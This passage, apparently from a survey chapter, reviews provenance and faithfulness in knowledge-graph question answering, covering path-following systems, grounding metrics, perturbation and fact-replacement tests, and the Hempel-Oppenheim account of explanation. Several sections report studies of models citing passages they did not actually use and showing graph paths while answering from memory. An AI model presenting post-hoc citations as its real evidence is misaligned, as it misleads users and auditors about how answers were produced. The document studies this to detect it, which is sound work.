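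A reader might never find those two entries, because the lists grow quickly. *Approximate Summaries for Why and Why-not Provenance (Extended Version)* (Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic, 2020) gives the example of an Airbnb analyst who asks why no shared rooms were available in a Seattle neighbourhood on a given date. This question has 2,160 failed derivations in a toy extract of six listings and about 15 trillion in the full dataset.

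Showing just one failed derivation isn't enough, because learning that one listing wasn't available at $130 doesn't explain why there were no shared rooms at any price. Lee and colleagues instead sample the failures and summarise them as patterns. One pattern is that no shared room in an apartment in the area was available on that date at any price. It covers about 12.8% of the failed derivations in the full dataset, so the analyst would need other patterns to account for the rest.

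Software can also look for the condition in the query that removed the expected result. *SPARTA* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) uses this approach to create benchmark questions. When a model-written query returns nothing, the software removes conditions until some rows appear, picks one row, and finds the condition that blocks it. The model then changes that condition, for example from "salary above 800,000" to "salary above 600,000".

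This repair is harmless in SPARTA because a model writes the question from the finished query. In a system that answers users, the same repair would produce an answer to a question the user didn't ask, possibly with a complete trace. Such a system should show the user the changed condition and ask for approval.

### When the graph changes

An answer that was correct last month may depend on a fact that an editor has since removed. *How and Why is An Answer (Still) Correct?* (Gaur, Bhattacharya and Bedathur, 2020) addresses this with HUKA, a system that keeps the answers to selected queries, and each answer's polynomial, up to date.

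Their example query pairs professors with people who have written papers with the professors' students. One pair, Stonebraker and Ramakrishnan, has the polynomial

e2 × e3 × e6 × e8 × e17 + e2 × e3 × e5 × e14 × e17

Deleting e14, the fact that Stonebraker advised a particular student, breaks the second derivation but leaves the first, so HUKA keeps the answer. Deleting e2 breaks both derivations, so HUKA removes the answer. HUKA uses an index from facts to answers to find the polynomials it must re-evaluate, so it doesn't have to run every query again.

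Additions are harder because a new fact can create answers that no stored polynomial covers. HUKA therefore also stores partial matches that are missing only one fact. If that fact is added, HUKA can complete the match and add the answer.

In a test on DBpedia with 117 million links and 215 queries, HUKA took 1.25 seconds on average to process an update, compared with 5.2 seconds for the fastest alternative. On YAGO2, a smaller graph tested with only four queries, the times were 0.12 and 5.7 seconds. The alternatives had to rerun every query that used the changed relation. HUKA doesn't support queries that count or sort results, or that contain other queries.

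Setting a withdrawn fact to 0 also needs care when a query contains "not". In the train example, the query excludes direct connections, so deleting a direct train between two cities could add that pair to the result. NPCS handles such exclusions with an extended algebra that has a difference operation.

A question-answering system could use the same method to warn people about old answers. It would save each answer's polynomial and, if a newspaper retracted an article, set every statement from that article to 0. It would then warn readers whose answers had no derivation left. Answers that could still be derived from other sources would remain valid.

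### What a complete trace proves

A complete trace proves which statements in the graph the query combined to return its answer. Anyone with the graph can rerun the query, or remove a statement and see whether the answer changes. The trace is much stronger evidence than a citation a model adds to its own text, because the database actually used the statements in the trace.

The trace doesn't prove that the query matches the user's question or that the statements match what the source means. A person can check both, but the checks require different skills. A film historian could spot the misread sentence about *Meesaya Murukku* without technical training, but would also need to read SPARQL, or trust someone else's translation of it, to find the missing relation in the *Labyrinth* query.

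The work may be manageable for a reader with the right skills. Park and colleagues report that three computer science students validated 3,300 generated questions in a total of about 1,493 working minutes, or roughly 27 seconds per question. The questions came from existing queries, so checking a query that a model wrote for a user's question might take longer.

A correct query over correct statements can still give an incomplete or wrong answer if the graph is missing facts. If a user asks for all of Ines Varga's films and the graph contains only three of the five, the answer will omit two, though each film listed will have a correct trace. If the user asks for her first film, the database will return the earliest one it has, with a trace to its actual release date. That answer is wrong if the graph lacks an earlier film, and no source passage in the trace would show that one is missing.

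## Answers reached by following paths through a graph

A model can explore the graph step by step, using what it has already found to decide where to go next, whereas a query has to specify the whole pattern in advance. To find where the director of The Lantern Ferry was born, the model goes from the film to Ines Varga and then to Hungary, and the system displays the two triples it followed as its explanation.

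A reader can follow such a path without knowing SPARQL. But unlike how-provenance, which is a database's record of the facts it used, a displayed path is selected by a model. In many systems the model then writes the answer separately, so the answer may not follow from the path.

### What the model decides

In *Reasoning on Graphs* (2023), the model writes a plan, a sequence of relations such as "directed by → born in", before it receives any facts. Software then retrieves the paths in the graph that follow this sequence, and the model uses them to answer.

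*Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) has the language model choose which paths to follow. At each step, the model picks up to three relations, then up to three of the items they lead to, and then judges whether it has enough evidence to answer. The search runs for at most three steps, which can take 22 calls to the model. If the evidence is still insufficient, the model answers using only the knowledge stored in its parameters.

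Even when a search of the graph appears to succeed, the model may have supplied the last step from memory. One of the paper's examples starts from Canberra and asks for a majority party, but the graph has no "majority party" relation. The model finds that Anthony Albanese is Australia's prime minister and supplies his party from memory. Every triple on the displayed path is in the graph, but the path ends at Albanese and doesn't include his party.

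A later system, Plan-on-Graph, also lets the model decide when to backtrack. The system tracks sub-objectives and explored paths, and the model reflects on its progress before it widens the search or backtracks (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*). Removing the reflection step lowered accuracy on three benchmarks.

### Compositional Chain-of-Relations

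Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, illustrate two weaknesses of these searches with a question asking for the American directors who have worked with a winner of the Best Actor Oscar. The graph lists 97 winners, so a search that keeps three of them misses every director who worked only with the other 94. Some items also lack a readable name. If Adrien Brody appears only as "m.0f4vbz", the model has no basis for keeping him.

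The other weakness is that earlier systems relied on the model's memory to check conditions such as "American", so a model might wrongly identify Tom Hooper, who is British, as American.

The new method has the model choose relations and never choose among the items in between. It answers the question as follows:

1. Software lists the relations that could extend the current chain. The model scores them, and the program keeps the best three and stores the alternatives.
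2. The model judges whether the chain is correct so far and whether it has reached the kind of item the question asks for. The program then extends the chain, backtracks, stops, or turns to a remaining condition.
3. The finished main chain is "award winner → worked with". It leads to a set of candidate directors that includes Steven Spielberg and Tom Hooper.
4. The model restates the remaining condition as "Among all directors, who is from America?" It decides that the condition applies to the directors, not the actors, and builds a constraint chain from them through "nationality" to America.
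5. Software combines both chains into one query.

In simplified form, the query is:

```
SELECT ?director WHERE {
  :BestActorOscar :awardWinner ?actor .
  ?actor :workedWith ?director .
  ?director :nationality :America
}
```

All 97 winners stay in play because the actor is a variable, and Hooper fails the last line. In set notation, the final answers are the candidates that also satisfy the constraint:

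E_final = E_cand ∩ E_con

A mistake in step 4 would be hard to spot. If the model applied the condition to the actors, the query would return directors of any nationality who had worked with an American winner, and a real path through the graph would still support each answer.

The program has two fallbacks. If it finds the candidates but can't build the constraint chain, it gives the model the list of directors to filter from memory, so the error about Hooper can return. It also uses this fallback for conditions with no matching relation in the graph, such as some comparisons and dates. If the main chain fails, the model answers from the question alone. The program logs which fallback it used.

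In one of the paper's examples, the user asks which of Nate Robinson's teams has the fight song "Bow Down to Washington". The main chain finds eight teams, and the constraint chain reduces them to the correct one, Washington Huskies football, in six model calls. Think-on-Graph uses 32 calls and Plan-on-Graph uses 30, and both fall back on memory and answer "University of Washington". However, the filter treats a missing fact as a failed condition, so the query would drop the right answer if the graph had no fight song for the Huskies football team.

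### Measuring how much came from the graph

Liu, Zhou and Wang introduce the Knowledge-Grounded Rate to measure how far a system's answers depend on the graph. Each answer gets a weight:

- 1 if executing a query on the graph produced the answer
- 0.5 if the graph supplied partial results, such as candidates, and the model used its own knowledge to settle the answer
- 0 if the answer came from parametric memory alone

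The rate is the average weight over all *N* questions, KGR = (1/N) Σ w(aᵢ), where aᵢ is the category of answer *i*. If six of ten answers come from a query, two from the first fallback and two from memory, the rate is (6 + 1 + 0)/10 = 0.7. A second measure, Faithful-F1, is the rate multiplied by the F1 score of the answers.

The main comparison used GPT-4.1-mini on two benchmarks. WebQSP consists mostly of questions that need one or two steps, while ComplexWebQuestions has longer chains and more conditions. Scores are percentages:

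| Method | WebQSP F1 | WebQSP rate | WebQSP Faithful-F1 | Complex F1 | Complex rate | Complex Faithful-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no graph | 47.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Think-on-Graph | 57.5 | 56.5 | 32.5 | 41.2 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 64.0 | 63.3 | 40.5 | 42.2 | 37.1 | 15.7 |
| Compositional Chain-of-Relations | 78.0 | 90.4 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 69.1 | 39.9 |

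The first row shows that the model reached an F1 of 47.7 on WebQSP without any graph. A graph-based system could therefore get many of these questions right without using its graph, and its accuracy alone would not reveal this.

The rate counts filtering a list from memory as half as grounded as running a query, but nothing in the experiments justifies that weighting. The average also hides the mix of answers. A rate of 69.1 could mean that 69.1% of answers came from queries and the rest from memory, or that 38.2% came from queries and the model settled all the others from partial results. An auditor could tell which if the shares of answers from queries, partial results and memory were published. The new method's lead on ComplexWebQuestions doesn't depend on the half credit, however, because even 38.2% is more than 37.1%, the most Plan-on-Graph could have reached.

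The half credit affects the paper's ablation test. Without the constraint chain, the rate on ComplexWebQuestions fell from 69.1 to 49.8. Some of that drop came from the scoring rule, because questions with conditions then went to the first fallback, which scores at most 0.5. The drop in F1 from 57.8 to 52.0 is better evidence that the constraint chain helps.

A more basic limitation is that the label depends on which branch of the program ran, so a query built from the wrong relations gets the full score even if its answer is wrong. The labels are also hard to apply to other systems. Think-on-Graph's rate of 56.5 on WebQSP is possible only if at least 13% of its answers counted as coming entirely from the graph, yet a language model writes every answer in that system.

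Another problem with Faithful-F1 is that it multiplies two averages over the whole test set. Suppose two systems each answer ten questions, five by query and five from memory. One gets only the query answers right, and the other gets only the memory answers right. Both have a rate of 0.5, an F1 of 0.5 and a Faithful-F1 of 0.25, although the second system never gave a correct answer from the graph. Multiplying weight by correctness for each question before averaging would give the first system 0.5 and the second 0.

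A stronger model can raise the rate without changing accuracy much. On 500 ComplexWebQuestions items with explicit conditions, replacing GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-5.4-mini raised the rate from 61.9 to 77.3, but accuracy rose only from 68.4% to 70.2%. The newer model may have completed more chains for questions that the older one already answered correctly with a fallback.

### Why the model chose the path

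Even when a query produces the answer, the model selects the relations in that query. The trace shows that the model selected "award winner", but not why it did so instead of selecting "award nominee". As with any model-written query, a model that learned in training that Spielberg is a correct answer may select relations that lead to him, and the answer would still get the full weight of 1. Readers can't detect this from the path alone, but they can test for it by removing or changing evidence. A log of the rejected relations would at least show the alternatives.

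Another approach, used in *KG-TRACES* (2025), is to have the model tag each claim in its reasoning as taken from the graph or inferred. Without seeing the tags, a judge compared the claims with the supplied paths and found that the paths supported 81.0% of the claims tagged as coming from the graph. The model might still have produced the supported claims from memory.

### Right answers from wrong paths

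A path can reach the right answer by coincidence. *Reward on Path* (Gao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which both "nationality" and "sibling → nationality" lead to the correct answer, but only the longer path reflects the question. The shorter one works because the siblings share a nationality. If an editor corrected the sibling's nationality, the shorter path would still return the old answer.

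Training can encourage such shortcuts. Many systems learn from any path that connects a question to its known answer, and *Reliable Reasoning Path* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the shortest ones. Gao and colleagues measured how well the correct answers identify the intended path. They took 200 training questions each from WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions, all with several paths to a correct answer, and ranked the paths by how closely their results matched the full set of correct answers. The top path was the one in the benchmark's annotated query 71.3% of the time on WebQSP but only 22.2% on ComplexWebQuestions.

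Their own method trains a small scoring model that treats all the paths reaching an answer as a group, learns which ones to credit, and penalises any path that also returns wrong items. It ranked the annotated path first 90.2% and 71.8% of the time. A question can have more than one reasonable path, so a mismatch isn't always an error.

*The Path Matters* (Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested path-following more directly. Small models chose one link at a time, and the item where they stopped counted as the answer. The researchers counted how many links they would have to add, remove or replace to make each path match a reference path. On questions about family relationships, Ministral 3 8B had the most correct answers (94.1%, against 91.1% for Gemma 4 E4B), but Gemma's paths were closer to the reference, needing 0.158 edits on average against Ministral's 0.208.

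They then ran a search modelled on Think-on-Graph, in which the model writes its answer after exploring. When the search kept only one path, Ministral's written answers were right 48.3% of the time, but the path ended at a correct answer only 30.3% of the time. In at least 18% of cases, the user would therefore have seen a correct answer beside a path that ended somewhere else, though some of those paths may have passed through the answer. Larger models probably navigate better, but they also remember more facts, which can let them answer correctly even when the search fails.

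### Restricting the model to real paths

A model that writes out its own path can invent links. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prevent this with a method called graph-constrained reasoning. Software first lists the paths up to a set length that start from the items in the question. It stores them in a prefix tree, where paths with the same beginning share a branch. As the model writes, the software blocks every token that would leave the tree:

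p′(yᵢ) ∝ p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) × v(y₁ … yᵢ)

Here *x* is the prompt, and *v* is 1 if the tokens so far begin a path in the tree and 0 otherwise. In the film graph, once the model has written "The Lantern Ferry → directed by →", it can continue only with "Ines Varga".

The constraint guarantees that every completed path exists in the graph, but the model still writes the answer freely. On ComplexWebQuestions, every path behind a correct answer existed in the graph with the constraint, compared with 48.1% without it, yet the share of questions answered correctly hardly changed. This suggests that many of the correct answers didn't depend on a real path, although it doesn't show where they came from.

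The constraint also doesn't ensure that the path fits the question. For a question about the historian Niall Ferguson's wife, one path ran from Ferguson to a child and then to the child's other parent. Both links are in the graph, but a child's parents aren't always married. When Gao and colleagues tested the method in 2026, its top path matched the annotated one for 72.0% of questions on WebQSP and 54.4% on ComplexWebQuestions. Their own generator, which lacks the constraint but learns from the path scores, reached 83.1% and 68.6%.

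Graphs built from retrieved text have the same problem. *PAGE-RAG* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the example question "Which city was the composer of *Interstellar* born in?" A path through the film's director, Christopher Nolan, is well connected but gives no evidence about the composer, Hans Zimmer. The method stores the reason for each link and marks down paths through items that connect to many others.

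Newer methods restrict other properties of the path. The survey by Liu, Chen and colleagues describes OntGQA, which uses types and relations compatible with an ontology, and Conformal Path Reasoning, which calibrates a set of paths to give a statistical guarantee of coverage. That guarantee assumes new questions resemble those used for calibration. The survey treats agreement with the intended question as a separate requirement that none of these checks establishes.

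*GraphRAFT* (2025) applies a similar constraint to queries in Cypher, another graph query language. Software looks up the links within two steps of the items in the question and blocks tokens that would produce a query the graph can't run. The model can't use a relation that doesn't exist, though it may still choose the wrong one.

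## Testing whether the graph influenced the answer

To test whether the graph influenced the answer, researchers change the evidence, run the model again and compare the answers. Neither a real path through the graph nor a high Knowledge-Grounded Rate shows that it did.

### Three conditions for a faithful citation

Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation by three conditions:

- The system retrieved the source.
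- The source supports the statement.
- The source causally affected the statement.

A reader can check a log to see whether the system retrieved a source, and can compare the source with the statement to judge whether it supports the statement. It is harder to establish whether the source affected the answer, because that depends on what the model would have written if the source had been different.

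The paper suggests two partial tests. In the first, someone alters the relevant information in the source, and the model should then either write a different statement or reach the same one in another way, such as from its own memory. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the citation was unfaithful. In the second, someone adds irrelevant material, and if the answer stays the same, the citation should too.

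In the paper, the researchers ran the second test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. The model answered search queries from five passages, with citations. The researchers then copied a short phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens, onto the end of a different passage and ran the model again. When the model had judged that passage relevant but hadn't cited it, it cited the passage for the copied phrase in 57% of cases. The figure was 55% for passages it had cited for something else, and 12% for random passages.

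The 57% is an early result from one model, tested on documents rather than graphs in a setting designed to provoke the error. It shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage. The answers didn't necessarily come from parametric memory, because the passage the model first cited was usually still in the prompt.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and added a control run without the copied phrase. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

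Citations moved like this for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of questions about Wikipedia, 9.1% on another, and 2.9% on a set based on web text. The control showed that counting every citation of the passage that received the phrase is worthless. When the original answer already cited that passage for another statement, the model cited it somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time with the phrase added, and every time without it. Wallat and colleagues describe counting only citations for the copied phrase, so their 55% may not have this flaw.

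Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was three percentage points worse on the web questions. They acknowledge that all these results can be read more charitably, because a model that cites a passage containing the words of a claim may simply be following the instruction to cite the passages.

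### Removing parts of a graph

The usual perturbation test for a graph removes one node (an item) or edge (a link), generates a new answer, and measures how much the answer changed. It repeats this for each part of the retrieved graph and ranks the parts by their effect on the answer.

*KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to multiple-choice medical questions. A language model first built a graph of about 53,000 nodes from medical articles. For each question, the software found the shortest path in the graph between the question's medical terms and added it to the model's context as text. It then removed nodes, edges and whole triples from the path, one at a time, and recorded whether the model chose a different option.

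One question asked how to classify a baby whose missing kidneys had caused low amniotic fluid, which left the lungs underdeveloped. The path linked the lung condition to low amniotic fluid through persistent pulmonary hypertension, and the model answered "an association". When the software removed pulmonary hypertension from the path, the model switched to "a sequence". The system therefore told the user that pulmonary hypertension was the most important condition for answering the question.

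The correct answer is "a sequence", since this is a textbook case of Potter sequence. The most influential node had led the model to the wrong option. Knowing this helps a developer find the cause of an error, but a patient or doctor could easily mistake "most important" for "best evidence".

Removing a whole triple had the most effect in 57 of 128 examples from one exam collection and 23 of 37 from another. This is unsurprising, since it removes the most information. The counts don't show how often no removal changed the answer, which an auditor would most want to know. The method needed about 20 model calls per question, compared with more than 60 for RAG-Ex, an earlier method that removes pieces of text.

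In KGRAG-Ex, removals near the start of the path changed the answer most often. *MissDiag* (2026) deleted evidence from several kinds of graph question-answering systems and found the most consistent harm when the missing evidence was next to the answer. The two findings are compatible, because paths in KGRAG-Ex usually run between two terms in the question and needn't end at the answer. *MissDiag* also found that removing context around the starting item could be harmless or even helpful, so a large effect can mean that the removed fact was distracting the model.

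### XGRAG's importance score

Multiple-choice answers either change or don't, but free-text answers need a measure of how much they changed. Li, Bladinieres and colleagues (2026), in *XGRAG*, use embedding similarity. If a₀ is the original answer and aₚ is the answer after the removal of part *p*, the importance of *p* is

Imp(p) = 1 − sim(a₀, aₚ)

The software then divides every score by the highest score for that question, so the most influential part always gets 1. Before the test, it merges duplicate nodes such as "Watson" and "Dr. Watson". Without merging, a duplicate could replace the removed node, and on one story the method's F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.41.

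Suppose a user asks where the director of The Lantern Ferry was born, and the removals have these invented results:

| Node removed | Similarity to original answer | Importance | After division by the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines Varga | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Hungary | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Documentary | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Now suppose the model knows the answer from training, and the removals only change its wording slightly. The three similarities might be 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995, which give importances of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005 before the division and 1.00, 0.50 and 0.25 after it. The display would still present Ines Varga as highly influential, although no removal changed the substance of the answer. A system should therefore show the scores from before the division and compare them with the variation between repeated runs on an unchanged graph.

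Embedding similarity can also miss a real change. "The director was Ines Varga" and "The director was Pál Orosz" are similar sentences, so the score could be low even though the answer is now wrong. For short factual answers, checking whether the name, date or value changed would be better.

### What the 14.81% gain measures

Li and colleagues report that XGRAG's explanations were 14.81% better than RAG-Ex's. This is the relative difference between two F1 scores:

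| Method | Part removed | F1 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Ex | Word | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| RAG-Ex | Sentence | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| XGRAG | Node | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| XGRAG | Edge | 0.52 | 0.65 |

Mean reciprocal rank is higher when a method places the most relevant item nearer the top of its list. The headline gain comes from comparing node removal with word removal. XGRAG's edge removal had a slightly lower F1 than RAG-Ex's word removal.

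A bigger problem is how the evaluation decides which parts are relevant. It counts a part as relevant if its embedding is similar enough to the model's original answer:

rel(p) = sim(a₀, p)

This standard doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. If one model gets "Hungary" from the graph and another gets it from training, and both write the same answer, the evaluation marks the same parts of the graph as relevant for both. It would therefore penalise the correct explanation for the second model, which is that no part of the graph mattered.

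The standard can also be wrong when the model did use the graph. If the answer is just "Hungary", the triple "The Lantern Ferry, produced in, Hungary" resembles it, but the place of production is irrelevant to where the director was born. The triple "The Lantern Ferry, directed by, Ines Varga" is an essential step but shares no words with the answer. An explanation that correctly ranked the "directed by" triple above the "produced in" triple could therefore receive a lower score.

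The gain is therefore mainly evidence that XGRAG's explanations are plausible, meaning that the parts it picks out look relevant to a reader. Li and colleagues acknowledge that semantic similarity may bias the evaluation. A stronger test would use invented facts, like those in the film graph. No model could remember these from training, so the researchers would know which triples the answer needed.

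The other evidence is also limited. The five models had between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Larger models retain more information from training, so removing parts of a graph may affect their answers less. Several comparisons used only the story of Goldilocks. The paper also reports that important nodes tended to be central in the graph, but its breakdown includes only the statistically significant correlations, which makes the relationship look stronger than it is.

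### When two facts each suffice

Take the earlier example in which either Ines Varga's birth in Hungary or her citizenship is enough to make The Lantern Ferry a film by a Hungarian director. If a user asks a model whether the film had a Hungarian director, and the model doesn't already know, the test gives these results:

| Triple removed | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| Birth | Yes |
| Citizenship | Yes |
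| Birth and citizenship | Unknown |

Single removals give both triples an importance of zero, although the answer depends on having at least one of them.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often this happens in long documents, where a chart and a sentence may state the same figure. They took questions that models answered correctly and hid either the one location that the benchmark lists as evidence or every location they had found:

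| Model | Correct answers tested | Still correct with listed location hidden | Still correct with all known locations hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when the researchers hid only the listed location of the fact, but not when they hid every copy. Hiding only the listed location would have wrongly suggested that these answers didn't depend on the document. The researchers chose questions whose facts had copies, so the percentages don't apply to all questions. In a separate sample, about one in five questions involved a fact with a copy that the benchmark didn't list.

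Removing the alternatives together remedies this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. For 20 retrieved triples, testing each one individually requires generating 20 new answers, testing every pair requires another 190, and testing every possible combination requires more than a million.

The Shapley value divides credit among facts by averaging each fact's contribution over every order in which the facts could be added. If birth and citizenship each suffice, whichever is added first gets all the credit, so each averages one half. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same contrast for duplicated AI agents, where removing one at a time gives them no credit, while a reasonable method should credit them equally. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies Shapley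 values to retrieved documents and notes that the calculation is feasible only for a small number of documents.

Looking for the copies first takes less work. Yuan and colleagues had a model find passages that stated the same fact, then hid them all. This closed 78% of the gap between hiding the listed location and hiding every known copy, but the search found copies on only 55% of the pages that had them. Hiding every block that contained the same key words or numbers lowered accuracy at least as much, but it hid three times the area and changed more answers that should have stayed the same.

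An ontology should make this search easier, because justifications and how-provenance already list the alternative derivations. For the film, they show that a tester should remove either the director triple or both the birth and citizenship triples. But a language model isn't limited to derivations that the ontology allows. It might guess that Varga is Hungarian because the film was a Hungarian production, so the list is a starting point and may be incomplete.

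Joint removal also can't identify which copy the model used. If birth and citizenship are both in the prompt and the answer fails only when both are missing, the model may have used either or both. The test supports the claim that the answer depended on this information, but not the stronger claim that it came from a particular triple.

### When the model already knows the answer

Joint removal fails to reveal the graph's influence when the model can also answer from memory. If a tester removes every triple about Chile and asks for its capital, almost any model will still answer "Santiago". This doesn't show that the graph had no influence, because the model may have taken the answer from the graph before the removal and from memory afterward.

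*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) shows how misleading it can be to test a model by removing its evidence. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, the model could produce the disputed value without any passages for 220 claims, so removing all the passages would have suggested that they didn't matter for any of those claims. But when the researchers changed the value in the passages, the model followed the changed version for 191 of the 220 claims (87%).

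A model's accuracy without a graph is a weak test of whether it answers from memory, because a model can know an answer and still take it from the graph when the graph is available. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) compares graph-based methods with a model that answers alone, and notes that the model's accuracy alone can neither confirm nor rule out memorisation.

### Adding facts that contradict memory

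Abbas and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing a fact instead of deleting it. They find a number or date that appears in both the answer and the passages, change it everywhere in the passages, and ask the question again. They attribute the claim to the passages if the new answer contains the changed value, and to the model's memory if it still contains the original.

A tester could change the release year of The Lantern Ferry in the graph from 1994 to 1991. An answer of "1991" would show that the graph determined the year, while "1994" would suggest that the model answered from memory. The tester would also need to change every other triple, title or description that mentions 1994, because the model could copy the original year from any of them. Abbas and colleagues initially forgot to change passage titles, and correcting this roughly halved their estimates.

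On 800 factual questions per model, they found these shares of claims that came from memory:

| Model | Claims from memory |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% |

These figures are much lower than Wallat and colleagues' 57%, but the two studies measure different things. Wallat and colleagues tested whether a copied phrase could lead the model to cite a passage, while Abbas and colleagues tested whether the model kept its answer when the passages contradicted it. Neither study gives a general rate of unfaithful citations.

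The four larger models still gave a citation for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about the same as for claims from the passages. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart, even though the passages now contained a different value.

The result also depends on how believable the false value is. With Qwen2.5-7B, changing a year by two to five years gave a memory rate of 4.6%, while changing it by 120 to 200 years gave 16.3%. Small changes make a fairer test, because a model that rightly rejects a nineteenth-century release date for the iPhone might still have relied on the passage when the date was correct.

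Larger models may also detect the change. Qwen2.5-14B reported both values and objected to the source in about a quarter of cases, while the smaller Qwen models almost never did. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. Excluding them would raise the model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. The strongest current models are likely to detect the change more often, so testers will need a clear rule for classifying such answers.

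*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) changed single edges in a small graph and asked questions that required two steps. Models often relied on facts learned in training instead, and some applied the changed fact where they should have used the learned ones. If a tester changes one edge in a longer path and the answer stays the same, the model may therefore have reasoned badly with the new fact rather than failed to use the graph.

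Replacement requires one new answer per claim and no access to the model's weights. It can test only claims whose value the software can replace. This was possible for about 70% of answers to the factual questions, but only 16.5% of longer explanations. Another 19% to 24% of cases were inconclusive because the new answer contained neither the original value nor the replacement. The tester also has to keep the false facts in a separate copy of the graph, where no user will see them.

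Asking the model to imagine that the evidence was wrong is not an adequate substitute for changing the graph. *When to Trust* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such prompts to improve a model's confidence estimates. They tell the model to assume that its previous answer was wrong because the retrieved context was poor, but the graph stays the same. A changed answer shows that the suggestion affected the model's output, which may be useful for judging confidence but doesn't measure the graph's influence.

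### Measurements inside the model

A tester who has the model's weights can look for signs of influence without generating a new answer. Abbas and colleagues compared the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages. If the passages barely change the model's certainty, it had probably already learned the value in training.

Each method's score is how often it ranked a claim from memory above a claim from the passages, where 0.5 is chance. The comparison averaged 0.79 across the six models, while removing one passage at a time averaged 0.61. The comparison also takes little compute, since the model only has to process the existing answer twice.

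But even the best detector was too inaccurate to use for warnings. At every threshold the researchers tried, more than half of its flags were wrong, partly because claims from memory were uncommon. The detector also measures what the model knew rather than what it used, and its score fell to 0.65 among claims that Qwen2.5-7B already knew. In practice, the software couldn't identify which value to examine, and checking every number in the answer reduced the overall score from 0.76 to 0.67.

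van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined how Llama-3.1-8B decides to add a citation. They ran each question with a relevant document and again with an irrelevant one, copied parts of the model's internal state from one run to the other, and measured whether it became more or less likely to start a citation.

The model's decision to cite a document depended heavily on whether the subject of the question also appeared in the document. When the prompt contained "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and a question about Uganda's capital, the model marked the second "Uganda" as a match, which helped trigger the citation. Its internal state at the answer, "Kampala", had less effect. This suggests that the model chooses its citations partly independently of its answers. However, the irrelevant documents were random facts, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would treat a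 document about Uganda that didn't name the capital.

Van Dort and Heuss restored more than 90% of missing citations and removed 9 of 13 unwanted ones by strengthening or weakening the relevant components. On harder questions with several documents, the share of answers with exactly the right citations rose from 0.1% to only 2.4%. Making a model cite more often also doesn't make it use the source, so the improved citations aren't necessarily faithful.

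Internal measurements may not carry over from one question to another. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work on attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Some heads seemed to favour the prompt and others the model's memory, but they could switch roles when the two conflicted slightly more or less. A tester would need to check the measurements against the effects of replacing facts for each model and type of question. When a model's weights are private, outside auditors have to rely on removing and replacing facts.

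## What kind of explanation a traced answer gives

Replacing a fact can show that a model took its answer from the graph, but a person who asks "why?" may not be asking about the model at all. The question can mean any of these:

- Why should I believe this?
- Why did the system give this answer?
- Why is this so in the world?

Suppose a patient asks whether leftover amoxicillin will treat influenza. The system answers that it won't, and displays three statements from the drug ontology, including the axiom that its owner could add:

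1. Amoxicillin is an antibiotic.
2. No antibiotic is an antiviral.
3. Only antivirals treat influenza.

A traced answer follows from the statements in the ontology or knowledge graph that it is traced to, so anyone who accepts those statements has a reason to believe the answer. The trace doesn't establish why the system gave the answer, because the model may have produced it from its training and the software may have attached the statements afterwards (post-rationalisation).

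The trace also doesn't explain why amoxicillin fails. Amoxicillin stops bacteria from building their cell walls, and the influenza virus has no cell wall. The drug ontology contains nothing about cell walls, so no derivation from it can mention them. Statement 3 comes closest, but it explains little, since an antiviral is by definition a drug that acts against viruses.

The patient probably needs only the first question answered. A developer investigating a wrong answer needs the second, and a pharmacology student needs the third.

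### Explanation as derivation

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws and particular conditions:

laws L₁ … Lᵣ and conditions C₁ … Cₖ together entail event E

The premises must be true and testable, and the derivation must depend on at least one of the laws. Hempel and Oppenheim also held that explanations and predictions have the same logical form and differ only in whether we already know that the event happened.

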